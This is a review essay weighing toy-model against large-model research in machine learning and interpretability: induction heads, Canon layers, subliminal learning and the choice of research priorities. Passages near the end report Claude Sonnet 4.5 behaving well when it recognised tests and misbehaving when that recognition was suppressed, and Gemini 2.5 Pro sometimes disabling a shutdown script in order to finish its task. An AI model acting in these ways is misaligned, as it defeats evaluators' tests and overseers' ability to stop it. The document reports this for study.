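This kind of weight analysis is much harder in a model with many layers and MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared, and make that token more probable. This test works on models of any size, and the paper applied it to 34 transformers over the course of training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

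"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, so a larger gap means the model benefits more from a long context. In models of very different sizes, the gap was under 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near its start.

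Induction heads formed during the same stage of training in which in-context learning developed, which was also the only stage where the training loss showed a bump. In a one-layer model, no induction heads formed and little in-context learning developed. The timing suggests a connection, but something else that happened during that stage could have caused both. Apart from a few runs on a different dataset, all the models trained on the same tokens in the same order.

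Olsson and colleagues then intervened in two ways. In the first experiment, they changed the architecture so that one layer was enough for an induction head. Each head mixed the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The head learns a number s between 0 and 1. When s is near 0, the key at "Okafor" is close to the key of "Ada", so the head no longer needs help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

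"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes an experiment that removed attention heads one at a time from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning, as measured in the paper, came from induction heads. The paper has no such results for its full-scale models, partly because of the computation required. The computation for a full set of removals grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much.

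| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the random-sequence test and also matched text more abstractly. One attended to the corresponding word in an English, French or German version of the same sentence. Another was given numerically labeled lines that followed a few templates, such as a month followed by an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template, even when the words differed. These examples show that a copying head can take part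 in looser kinds of matching, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023) extended the search to OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters. A small set of its heads scored highly on matching and copying, and these overlapped with the heads that mattered for particular tasks. Induction heads, first found in two-layer models, therefore also exist in a model of this size. The overlap is weaker evidence that they support in-context learning than removing them and seeing the ability disappear would be.

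In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which extract a compact representation of the task from the examples in a prompt, such as "give the opposite of the word". Across 12 language models, removing function vector heads hurt performance on tasks given by example more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

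Yin and Steinhardt's result narrows the claim by Olsson and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a long context lowers the loss on ordinary text, where names and phrases recur and copying helps directly. Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks defined by a few examples. Olsson and colleagues had also warned that their evidence was stronger for the moment when in-context learning appears than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the score stayed constant. Large models do have induction heads that use the same mechanism, but these heads account for a smaller share of in-context learning than the two-layer models suggested.

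### Canon layers

A previous-token head spends attention on moving information one position along. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's series *Physics of Language Models* proposes a cheaper way to do this, which came out of synthetic pretraining tasks for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. A Canon layer adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

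The symbol ⊙ means that each number in a vector has its own weight. Allen-Zhu inserts Canon layers at up to four places in every transformer block, which adds between 0.07% and 0.15% to the parameters. In the first blocks, a Canon layer can perform step 1 in the list above. But most of the gain on the synthetic multi-step tasks came from later blocks, so removing the need for a previous-token head cannot fully explain it.

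Several earlier architectures already used similar short convolutions to mix neighbouring tokens, usually at a single place in the block. Results on the synthetic tasks suggested that this seemingly minor component was among the most important in the design, and showed where else to put it.

#### The test at 8 billion parameters

The first attempt to confirm the benefit of Canon layers on real text failed. Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, a typical budget for academic research, and the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* repeated the comparison using models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so the study varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds.

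Canon layers helped in every matched pair of transformers. The average gain over 13 standard benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, and in each setting the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final score after about 28% fewer tokens. This estimate ranged from 26% to 34% under reasonable changes to the smoothing or the target score. A simple implementation made each training step about 13% slower, which would reduce the time saved to roughly a fifth. A better implementation made each step only 2–3% slower.

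Results on the synthetic tasks also led to two predictions about linear models, which compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size instead of letting attention draw on every earlier token. These models already contain a short convolution. Extra Canon layers were predicted to help gated linear attention, the simplest of these models, the most, and to bring it level with the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet. Both predictions held on the average of 13 benchmarks, where the two designs scored within 0.3 points of each other at every size.

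Large linear models were also weak at retrieval, as predicted. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's years of birth, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers answered more than 97% of the questions correctly and the best linear model of that size answered 68%, a gap that the standard benchmarks had not shown.

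#### What did not hold

Some predictions were not confirmed in the large models, and some results contradicted them. In the synthetic tasks, transformers learned to combine several facts faster than linear models did. To test this on the large models, Allen-Zhu stated three people's birth years, introduced three more people by saying only whose birth year each of them shared, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing scores 33%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, and every other model stayed within five points of guessing. Because almost no model had learned the skill, the test could not show which design learns it faster.

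Extra Canon layers also lowered the MMLU score of the smallest Mamba2 model, another linear design, by two to three points. For transformers, the recipe combined Canon layers with a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain cannot be attributed to Canon layers alone. Both the data and the number of tokens had changed since the failed attempt, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which change made the gain visible.

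There is a little outside evidence. Allen-Zhu notes that two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since added short convolutions, though in somewhat different places. This suggests that the teams behind them found the component useful, but an independent matched comparison would be stronger evidence.

Allen-Zhu goes further, concluding that synthetic tasks are more sensitive than large-scale pretraining to differences between architectures. The history of Canon layers supports this, since the failed test at 100 billion tokens turned out to be too weak. But researchers can also use this argument to defend a wrong prediction, because they can explain away any difference that appears only on synthetic tasks by saying the language model was too small or poorly trained. A run with ten times as many tokens settled the matter for Canon layers, but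 no run has yet settled the prediction about combining facts.

### Instabilities that appear at high learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, reproducing the failures of very large transformers in small ones by raising the learning rate. In one of these failures, attention scores grow too large. If a head chooses between two positions whose scores differ by 2, it gives them 88% and 12% of its attention, and a small change in the scores shifts the balance. If the scores differ by 20, the weaker position gets about two billionths, and small changes have practically no effect. The head is then stuck on one position, and gradient descent has almost no signal to correct it. Normalizing queries and keys before the head multiplies them limits how far apart the scores can drift.

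One training failure comes from the output layer. To turn scores into probabilities, a model divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, Z. Adding the same amount to every score changes Z but not the probabilities, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from drifting. A remedy called z-loss adds a small multiple of (log Z)² to the loss, which keeps Z close to 1. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models and found that z-loss, which was developed for large models, worked there too.

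These reproductions were useful because the researchers could vary one setting at a time and see where training broke down. With one or two large runs, they could only have recorded that training failed. The small models also showed that size was not the only cause. The runs in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* are consistent with this. The models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters used z-loss and normalized queries and keys, but the 8-billion model used neither, because its preliminary runs had been stable without the normalization. The 8-billion model was trained at learning rates of 0.002 and 0.003, well below the 0.01 at which Wortsman and colleagues had predicted trouble for their larger model, though the two recipes differ in other ways.

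### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that did not fit a strict format. They then fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. The effect appeared when both models shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed.

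Hidden meanings in the numbers could not easily explain that last result, because another model should have been able to pick them up as well. The researchers instead proved that, under certain conditions, imitation pulls a student towards its teacher whatever the data. The core of the argument is short. Let the student start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher have weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave it the trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each weight. One gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

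Δ = η JᵀJδ, and therefore δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student's weight change never points away from the teacher's. Suppose the output on an unrelated input is w₁ + 0.5w₂, and the teacher's trait came from raising w₂ by 1. The teacher's output on this input is then 0.5 higher. With a step size of 0.2, one imitation step raises the student's w₁ by 0.1 and its w₂ by 0.05, so the student moves partly towards the trait even though the input is unrelated to it. If the student starts from different weights, its Jacobian J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

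To show the effect in a simple network, Cloud and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They gave a small classifier three extra outputs that stood for no digit and trained it as usual on the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to imitate only the extra outputs, using only images of random noise. The student classified more than half of the real test digits correctly, though it had seen no digits or labels in training. A student with different starting weights did not reach this accuracy.

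The theorem covers a single small training step, while fine-tuning a language model takes many, so the proof does not guarantee the owl result. The digit classifier partly addresses this limitation, because it went through full training and its result depended on the same condition. This is better evidence that the small and large cases share a cause than a similar-looking curve would be.

Reproducing an effect in a small model can be misleading if the supposed cause isn't tested. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* started from a lesson learned in training Claude, Anthropic's language model, that explaining the reason for a behaviour can make it generalize better than examples alone. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to box its final answers to maths questions, then tested it on other kinds of question. After training on examples alone,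 it boxed 10% of its answers. When every training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems also raised the rate, from 10% to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. Much of the effect in the small model therefore did not depend on explaining the behaviour.

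### Scaled-down models as predictors

Developers of large models often use scaled-down models to choose training data or settings for the full-size run. This works only if changes that help a small model also help a large one, and two studies have measured how often they do.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for the largest models, which had 760 million parameters and took 175 times as much computation to train. The agreement broke down for models with 40 million parameters on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering, but not on the other four tests.

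On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the smallest models were no more accurate than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell across datasets with those of the large model. The small models could therefore predict the large model's performance, though a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have discarded them as useless.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data were much better than randomly chosen data, whatever the small model's size, but the advantage began to shrink when the small model used a quarter of the large one's computation. So a small model can be good enough to compare whole datasets but less precise when choosing individual texts. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, so the results are not direct evidence about models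 a thousand times larger.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, held the data fixed and varied the models. They asked whether a scaling law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters would predict the loss of a model with 268 million. The law has the form

loss = ε + ζ/pᵃ + η/dᵇ

where p is the number of parameters, d the amount of data, and ε the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other symbols are constants to fit. The prediction succeeded, but only after a search through many training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate.

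Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Finding a good setting would therefore take about 13 random attempts on average for the smaller model and about 4 for the larger. Few researchers search as widely as the smallest models require, so an idea that fails in a small model may have failed only because of its settings. A wide search is feasible at this size, because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

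Predictions over a longer range were much less reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of ε varied so much. They illustrated the problem by asking whether a transformer should normalize its vectors before or after each layer's computation. Normalizing before was easier to tune and gave lower loss over the sizes they tested. The fitted curves implied that normalizing after would eventually give lower loss if each design had its own ε, but that normalizing before would stay ahead if both shared one. Years earlier, the field had settled on normalizing before, so the experiment recovered a known answer.

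Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model, because two models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models predict the effects of changing the data quite well, but they compared small and large models on the same test and did not assume that pretraining loss stands for other abilities. A small model's results on a particular test can thus be a fair guide to a large model's results on that test, even though the small model's pretraining loss is a poor guide to the data that the large model needs.

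### What the cases have in common

| Finding | First seen in | Condition common to the small and large models | Check at the other size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Two-layer language models | Ordinary text, in which names and phrases recur | Announced in the first paper, published within three months |
| Canon layers | Synthetic tasks, under 100 million parameters | A need to combine neighbouring tokens | No clear gain at 100 billion tokens, a consistent gain at a trillion or more |
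| Training instabilities | Very large transformers | A learning rate too high for the model | Small models predicted a failure that a larger run confirmed |
| Subliminal learning | Fine-tuned language models | Student and teacher with the same starting weights | Theorem and digit classifier in the same paper |

In three of the four cases, researchers built the small experiment around a condition they knew held in large models. Elhage and colleagues simplified the architecture but kept ordinary text, so their models could develop induction heads for the same reason a large model does. In the other two, the large model had already shown the effect, so researchers could look for the setting that produced it. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is a further case, since researchers suspected it in larger networks before demonstrating it in toy models.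 By contrast, the toy network for modular addition had a fixed modulus, and the part of its circuit tied to that modulus did not appear in Llama-3.1-8B.

Canon layers are the exception because their benefit carried over from artificial tasks to ordinary text, which nobody could be sure would happen. It probably helped that the tasks tested something very general. Almost any prediction about text depends on the last few tokens, and existing architectures already mixed neighbouring tokens in a limited way. The synthetic tasks were less reliable guides to more specific skills, and the prediction about combining facts has not yet had a fair test.

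In all four cases, the researchers planned to check the finding in a model of another size, and this plan affected how they defined the finding. Olsson and colleagues needed a definition of induction heads that they could apply to a model with 13 billion parameters, so they replaced the analysis of weights with a test on random sequences. Other groups could then run the same test on models that the original team had never seen. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures still have no version that can be applied across models in this way.

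The pattern may partly reflect selection, because teams have less reason to publish large-scale checks that find nothing. Planning work on larger models also doesn't guarantee that a finding will hold in them. Von Oswald and colleagues called for such work, but the strong form of their idea, that in-context learning is gradient descent, did badly when Shen and colleagues tested it on a language model.

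## Where research effort is best spent

The mixed record of toy-first discoveries has led some researchers to argue that the field should spend less effort on them. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have found few toy-first effects in large models.
2. A toy-first effect with no counterpart has little value.
3. The same effort would yield more if researchers spent it on large models.
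4. Researchers can tell in advance which toy findings will transfer.

If the first three premises are true, the average toy project is a poor use of research effort. The fourth premise matters because cutting all toy projects would also end the ones that would have succeeded. The same premise can also support the opposite conclusion, since researchers who can recognize a promising toy project have a reason to continue it.

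Jeffares and van der Schaar make the fullest case of this kind, though a moderate one. They argue that explaining an effect such as grokking for its own sake achieves little. They still want researchers to study such effects, but as a way to improve general theories of deep learning.

### How many toy findings have reached large models

Jeffares and van der Schaar discuss edge cases, meaning effects that challenge researchers' intuitions but do not appear prominently in practical deep learning. Their three examples, double descent, grokking and lottery tickets, attract a great deal of work. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these effects had 7,272 citations in total. At NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, 149 accepted papers mentioned at least one of the three by name.

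These examples cannot show how often toy findings transfer, because findings that transfer are not counted as edge cases. Jeffares and van der Schaar do not claim to have measured a rate, and they presume that most unexpected effects in deep learning do appear in practice.

Of eight findings made first in toy models, only induction heads and Canon layers have clear counterparts in models with billions of parameters. Two others carried over in part. Language models encode numbers much as a toy network trained on modular addition does, and lottery tickets survived in larger image networks in a weaker form. Grokking, double descent, in-context learning as gradient descent and the fading of in-context learning have no clear counterparts in models with billions of parameters.

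Only two of the eight searches have clearly succeeded, but some of the other findings have hardly been tested. Examples include the fading of ordinary in-context learning in large language models and grokking in full-size models trained for many passes over a small dataset.

How many toy-model discoveries have counterparts in large models depends on what counts as a counterpart. Grokking in the strict sense has not been found in pretraining, but three groups reported something like it under looser definitions. If it is enough for a method to work on large models too, the modular-addition study succeeded, because its Fourier analysis and ablation also worked on language models.

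Findings that carry over to large models tend to lose their association with toy models. Researchers now treat induction heads as an ordinary part of a language model. Grokking is still associated with toy models partly because nobody has clearly found it anywhere else. The most famous effects have not been clearly found in large models in their original form, but the record is too small and uneven to give a reliable estimate of how often toy-model findings carry over.

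### The value of an effect that stays in the toy model

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge research by its consequences for technology and society, a principle they call sociotechnical pragmatism. On this view, even a narrow explanation may help someone fix an effect that causes trouble in practice, but explaining an effect that causes none may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

Some researchers distinguish between two kinds of explanation. A narrow ad hoc hypothesis fits the setting it was developed for but makes no reliable predictions elsewhere. A broad explanatory theory covers a general aspect of deep learning, such as how error changes with model size. They take the idea of an ad hoc hypothesis from the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticized scientists for rescuing a theory with additions that had no testable consequences.

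#### The prime-number theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd hypothesis to show how easily anyone can produce a narrow one. They rounded a network's weights to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance in one experiment on double descent and another on grokking. Their mock explanation was that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data make a network favour prime weights. An engineer who believed it might waste effort trying to improve networks by controlling how many primes they contain.

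The match comes from the size of the weights. Small weights never count as prime because they round to 0 or 1, and neither is prime. With invented numbers, weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3 all round to 0, while weights of 1.8, 3.1 and 4.9 round to the primes 2, 3 and 5. In the grokking experiment, most weights started small and grew later, as test accuracy rose. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also had more weights to count.

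The parody shows that a quantity can follow a learning curve without explaining it, since nobody expects rounding a network's weights to primes to make it generalize. This is a reason for caution about measures such as the one Li and colleagues proposed for monitoring generalization, whose high correlations were each calculated from fewer than ten checkpoints. The warning applies less to explanations that researchers have tested by intervening, such as that of Varma and colleagues, who predicted ungrokking before they observed it.

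Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even weight size, the hidden cause in their parody, may not be a useful explanation. That seems too strict. Liu and colleagues used weight size to produce grokking on handwritten digits and to remove it from modular addition, so the explanation led to predictions outside its original setting.

An explanation can also be narrow without being ad hoc. The account of the modular-addition circuit applies to one kind of network on one task, but it correctly predicted which parts of the network mattered. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that placing an explanation on their scale takes some judgement. It would help to assess separately how widely an explanation applies and how well researchers have tested it.

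#### Refuting general claims

An effect that never occurs in a large model can still refute a general theory, because a claim about all networks is false if it fails in one. The main example in Jeffares and van der Schaar is the bias–variance tradeoff, the textbook principle that double descent seemed to contradict. An engineer who relied on the tradeoff would stop enlarging a model once error began to rise, and might never try a much larger one that does better.

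The clock and pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues disproved another general assumption, that networks with perfect accuracy on the same task must use the same algorithm. Neither refutation shows what large models do, but both removed a reason to assume that researchers already knew.

Some benefits of this research are accidental. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, grokking led Prieto and colleagues to notice numerical instabilities in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable alternative. Other researchers who started from grokking found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after ordinary validation scores have levelled off. Work on edge cases has therefore had useful results, but we can't tell from these examples what the same people would have found if they had worked on something else.

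#### Nanda's view of his own study

Neel Nanda, first author on the modular-addition study, and his colleagues presented their result as proof that researchers can fully reverse engineer a trained network, and that doing so can be invaluable for understanding its training. Looking back, Nanda still values the proof, but thinks people overrate both the algorithm and what it taught them about grokking. He considers grokking a fragile state that needs just the right settings and a great deal of repetition, and so a misleading guide to how language models learn.

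He also thinks that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret than the network in his study. He saw little use for his specific techniques on real models, though he hoped they might help explain how language models add. Later studies found Fourier features in language models, which partly fulfilled that hope.

Nanda credits the modular-addition study with drawing new researchers into interpretability, the field that examines how models work internally. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he said it also influenced his own plans. It was one of the results that made him think researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He now believes this ambition has not worked out well, although he thinks it was right to try. A toy study can therefore attract people to a field and also give them too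 much confidence in a method.

### Toy models as instruments

The best defence of toy models is that they are useful laboratory instruments. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity with peas because he could cross them and count their traits, not because peas represented all living things. Medical researchers use mice because they can run controlled experiments on them, even though many treatments that cure mice fail in people. A small network trained on a known rule gives researchers similar control, since they can sometimes trace its entire computation. They can then check which findings hold in a larger model and which reappear in a different form.

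Toy models are also a quick way to test a method that does not work well yet. Suppose someone invents an automatic way to find circuits. They can run it on Nanda and colleagues' network, which relies on five frequencies, and see whether it finds all five. If it finds two, they can look for the fault in an afternoon. On a large language model, nobody would know how many parts there were to find, so they could mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

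Drug developers must test a treatment on people, not just mice, before they sell it, but researchers can publish a toy-model study without testing its findings on a large model, and they often do. A method's success on a toy model is weak evidence that it will work at scale. For example, nobody has yet adapted the progress measures for modular addition to a language model. Failure is stronger evidence that a method won't work at scale, because one that cannot recover a known answer from a small network is unlikely to find an unknown answer in a large network.

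### The alternative of working on large models

The interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. It now picks problems it believes must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to go well. The team was disappointed by progress on the earlier goal, and it thought models had become capable enough to display behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they are being tested.

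Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test with those on a prompt that suggested a real conversation. When they subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a detailed understanding of the model.

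#### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team also drew a lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features that, ideally, people can interpret. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately.

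The team learned more once it asked what sparse autoencoders could do. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

This is good evidence for setting concrete tasks, but it does little to show that research on large models is more productive than research on small ones. The team studied sparse autoencoders in language models, and researchers had scaled the technique up to leading models, yet the team still spent months improving a number it did not know how to interpret. It helped to have a task that the technique could clearly fail. Toy models can provide such tasks because researchers know the rule in advance.

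*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not rule out toy models, but it warns that they are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying their quirks. It therefore calls for a toy project to have a more convincing goal and a better test of progress than a project on a realistic model.

#### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper has criticized how interpretability researchers choose toy tasks. They rarely explain why they picked a task, so readers cannot tell whether they tried others and dropped them. They can also work out a solution to the task beforehand, which makes the mechanism easier to guess. This is unrealistic because people use neural networks for problems whose solutions they cannot write down.

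Casper also objects that the analysis takes too much expert labour to keep up with larger models and has given engineers few competitive tools. He supports exploratory work, but not as the largest share of the field's effort.

Knowing the rule a toy model learns is an advantage, but it doesn't show how the network applies that rule. Researchers who knew the rule still misinterpreted networks that perform multiplication until *The Discrete-Log Clock* corrected the interpretation. The correction was possible because the networks were small enough for others to check.

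#### Cost, access and confounding

Studying a finished large model can be cheap, but studying how training affects one is expensive, because researchers need many runs to separate one cause from another. A single 8-billion-parameter run in the Canon layer study cost about $100,000.

The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its task. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need a training run, and a toy model could not have answered their question.

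Access to models and computing power is a harder problem. The team acknowledges that being inside Google gives it leading models, their training data and a great deal of computing power, but believes its approach suits outsiders too because simple methods need little equipment. That is true for questions about finished models, but questions about training require checkpoints that few developers publish. Jeffares and van der Schaar, who also value the low cost of edge cases, add that simple settings suit mathematical analysis and that the work does not require beating the best benchmark score.

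Large models also make it harder to separate causes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the subtracted vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this but lists it as an important possibility to check. In a small network, researchers can often settle such a question by removing one component at a time.

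Large models therefore look like the better choice for questions about what a particular model does. The case for them is weaker on questions about how training produces a behaviour, because those need controlled comparisons that few people can afford at scale. Even the largest current model is a stand-in for the future models the team is most concerned about. The team says that most insights into a model very unlike those are useful mainly as evidence about which methods work. Defenders of toy models make much the same argument.

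#### Critics of the pragmatic approach

One reader objected in a comment on the announcement that planning for practical impact steers people away from important science. The reader argued that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what his theory would make possible, especially before developing it. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh complains that the team mixes two aims and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score.

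Others see merit on both sides. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to the announcement, agrees that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that the pragmatic approach and the ambition to understand networks completely are both missing something. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends deep causal theories because they lead to new techniques and products, but also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method.

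The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team thinks curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably move towards practical work.

That is mostly an impression. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, but that figure alone isn't enough to determine which kind of work has too many people. The team itself finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

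### Predicting what will transfer

Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one. Funders try to predict the practical impact of research, and scientists constantly judge which projects will lead to publishable results. This makes it plausible that researchers have some skill at prediction, but not that they have enough to decide which toy projects to stop.

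Predictions from toy models have a mixed record. Allen-Zhu correctly predicted from synthetic tasks that Canon layers would help language models. Lottery tickets seemed likely to reduce the compute needed for training, but they never did.

One pattern in the successes is that the small model shared a condition with large ones, such as training on ordinary text in the case of induction heads. This may be a useful rule for choosing projects, but it comes from a few cases seen in hindsight. Researchers could test it by recording forecasts based on it before anyone searches a large model. If the forecasts are accurate, findings given a 60% chance of transferring should transfer about six times as often as those given a 10% chance.

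The DeepMind team relies more on early checks than on foresight. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and drops it if not. Researchers who want to continue should set a new limit, and extend it no more than once unless they have found an objective test of their idea. The team allows more time for work with slow feedback, such as designing architectures.

A strict deadline would have ended the work on Canon layers after the first trial on real text, which showed no clear gain. Early checks work best when a promising idea shows gains early, and researchers may not know in advance whether theirs will.

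### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the four premises affect one another. Let c be the cost of a toy project, p the chance that its finding transfers, V its value if it transfers and v its value if it does not. Its expected value per unit of cost is

(pV + (1 − p)v) / c

If projects on large models return r per unit of cost, the toy project is equally good when p reaches

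p* = (rc − v) / (V − v)

Suppose, for illustration, that a toy project takes 2 units of effort, and that its finding is worth 20 units if it transfers and 1 if it does not. A project on a large model takes 8 units of effort and is worth 16 on average, so r = 16/8 = 2. The break-even chance of transfer is then (2 × 2 − 1) / (20 − 1) = 3/19, or about 16%.

The break-even chance is sensitive to v, the value of a finding that does not transfer. If v is 0, the break-even chance is 20%. If v is 3, because the project also trains a researcher or refutes a theory, it falls to about 6%. If v is 4, the toy project is as good as the alternative even if its finding never transfers. The break-even chance is equally sensitive to r, the return on large models. If r is 1 instead of 2, the break-even chance is 5%, and if r is 3, it is 26%.

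These figures leave out the effort of checking whether a toy result transfers. Suppose checking one finding on a large model takes 4 units of effort, and a finding has its full value only after a successful check.

| Findings that researchers check | Average cost per project | Break-even chance of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None, because no check is necessary | 2 | 16% |
| All | 6 | 58% |
| Half, including every finding that would transfer | 4 | 37% |
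| Half, chosen at random | 4 | 74% |

The last two rows show the value of predicting which findings will transfer. If researchers could predict this perfectly, checking half of the findings would be worthwhile at half the chance of transfer needed when they choose that half at random. Reducing the effort per check also helps. If a check took 1 unit instead of 4, researchers could check every finding and break even at a 26% chance of transfer. The random-sequence test for induction heads is useful partly because it takes little effort.

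Two clear successes in eight findings is a rate of 25%, which is above some of these thresholds and below others. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%. People who disagree about the value of an untransferred finding can therefore accept the same record and reach opposite conclusions.

The average is also a poor guide to the next project. Researchers have already proposed many explanations of grokking, and several searches in language models have found no clear case of it in the strict sense. Another narrow explanation is therefore less likely to transfer than a study of a new effect. It would also be worth less if it did not transfer, because earlier work has already provided the other benefits, such as refuting theories and training researchers. The argument for spending less is strongest for further explanations of the famous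 edge cases and much weaker for toy models in general.

### Practices for a toy study

Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend describing an effect carefully before trying to explain it. Researchers should find out which data, architectures and training settings produce it, and the simplest and most complex cases in which it occurs. Shared code would save each new team from rebuilding the same experiment. Researchers should also say how their study might serve a broader goal, such as better generalization, and compare their explanation of the effect with existing ones.

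They also want researchers to state a falsifiable hypothesis, record it before running the experiment, and publish negative results. One item on their checklist is whether the metric or the size of the initial weights could have produced the effect.

The DeepMind team recommends starting a project with a goal that matters for future models and a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards that goal. When the purpose is understanding, the proxy task can be a prediction about the effect of an intervention. The team wants the prediction to be about the model's behavior, because a claim about features inside the model is easier to satisfy by mistake. It also recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones, and asking someone outside the project to help judge progress when the time limit expires.

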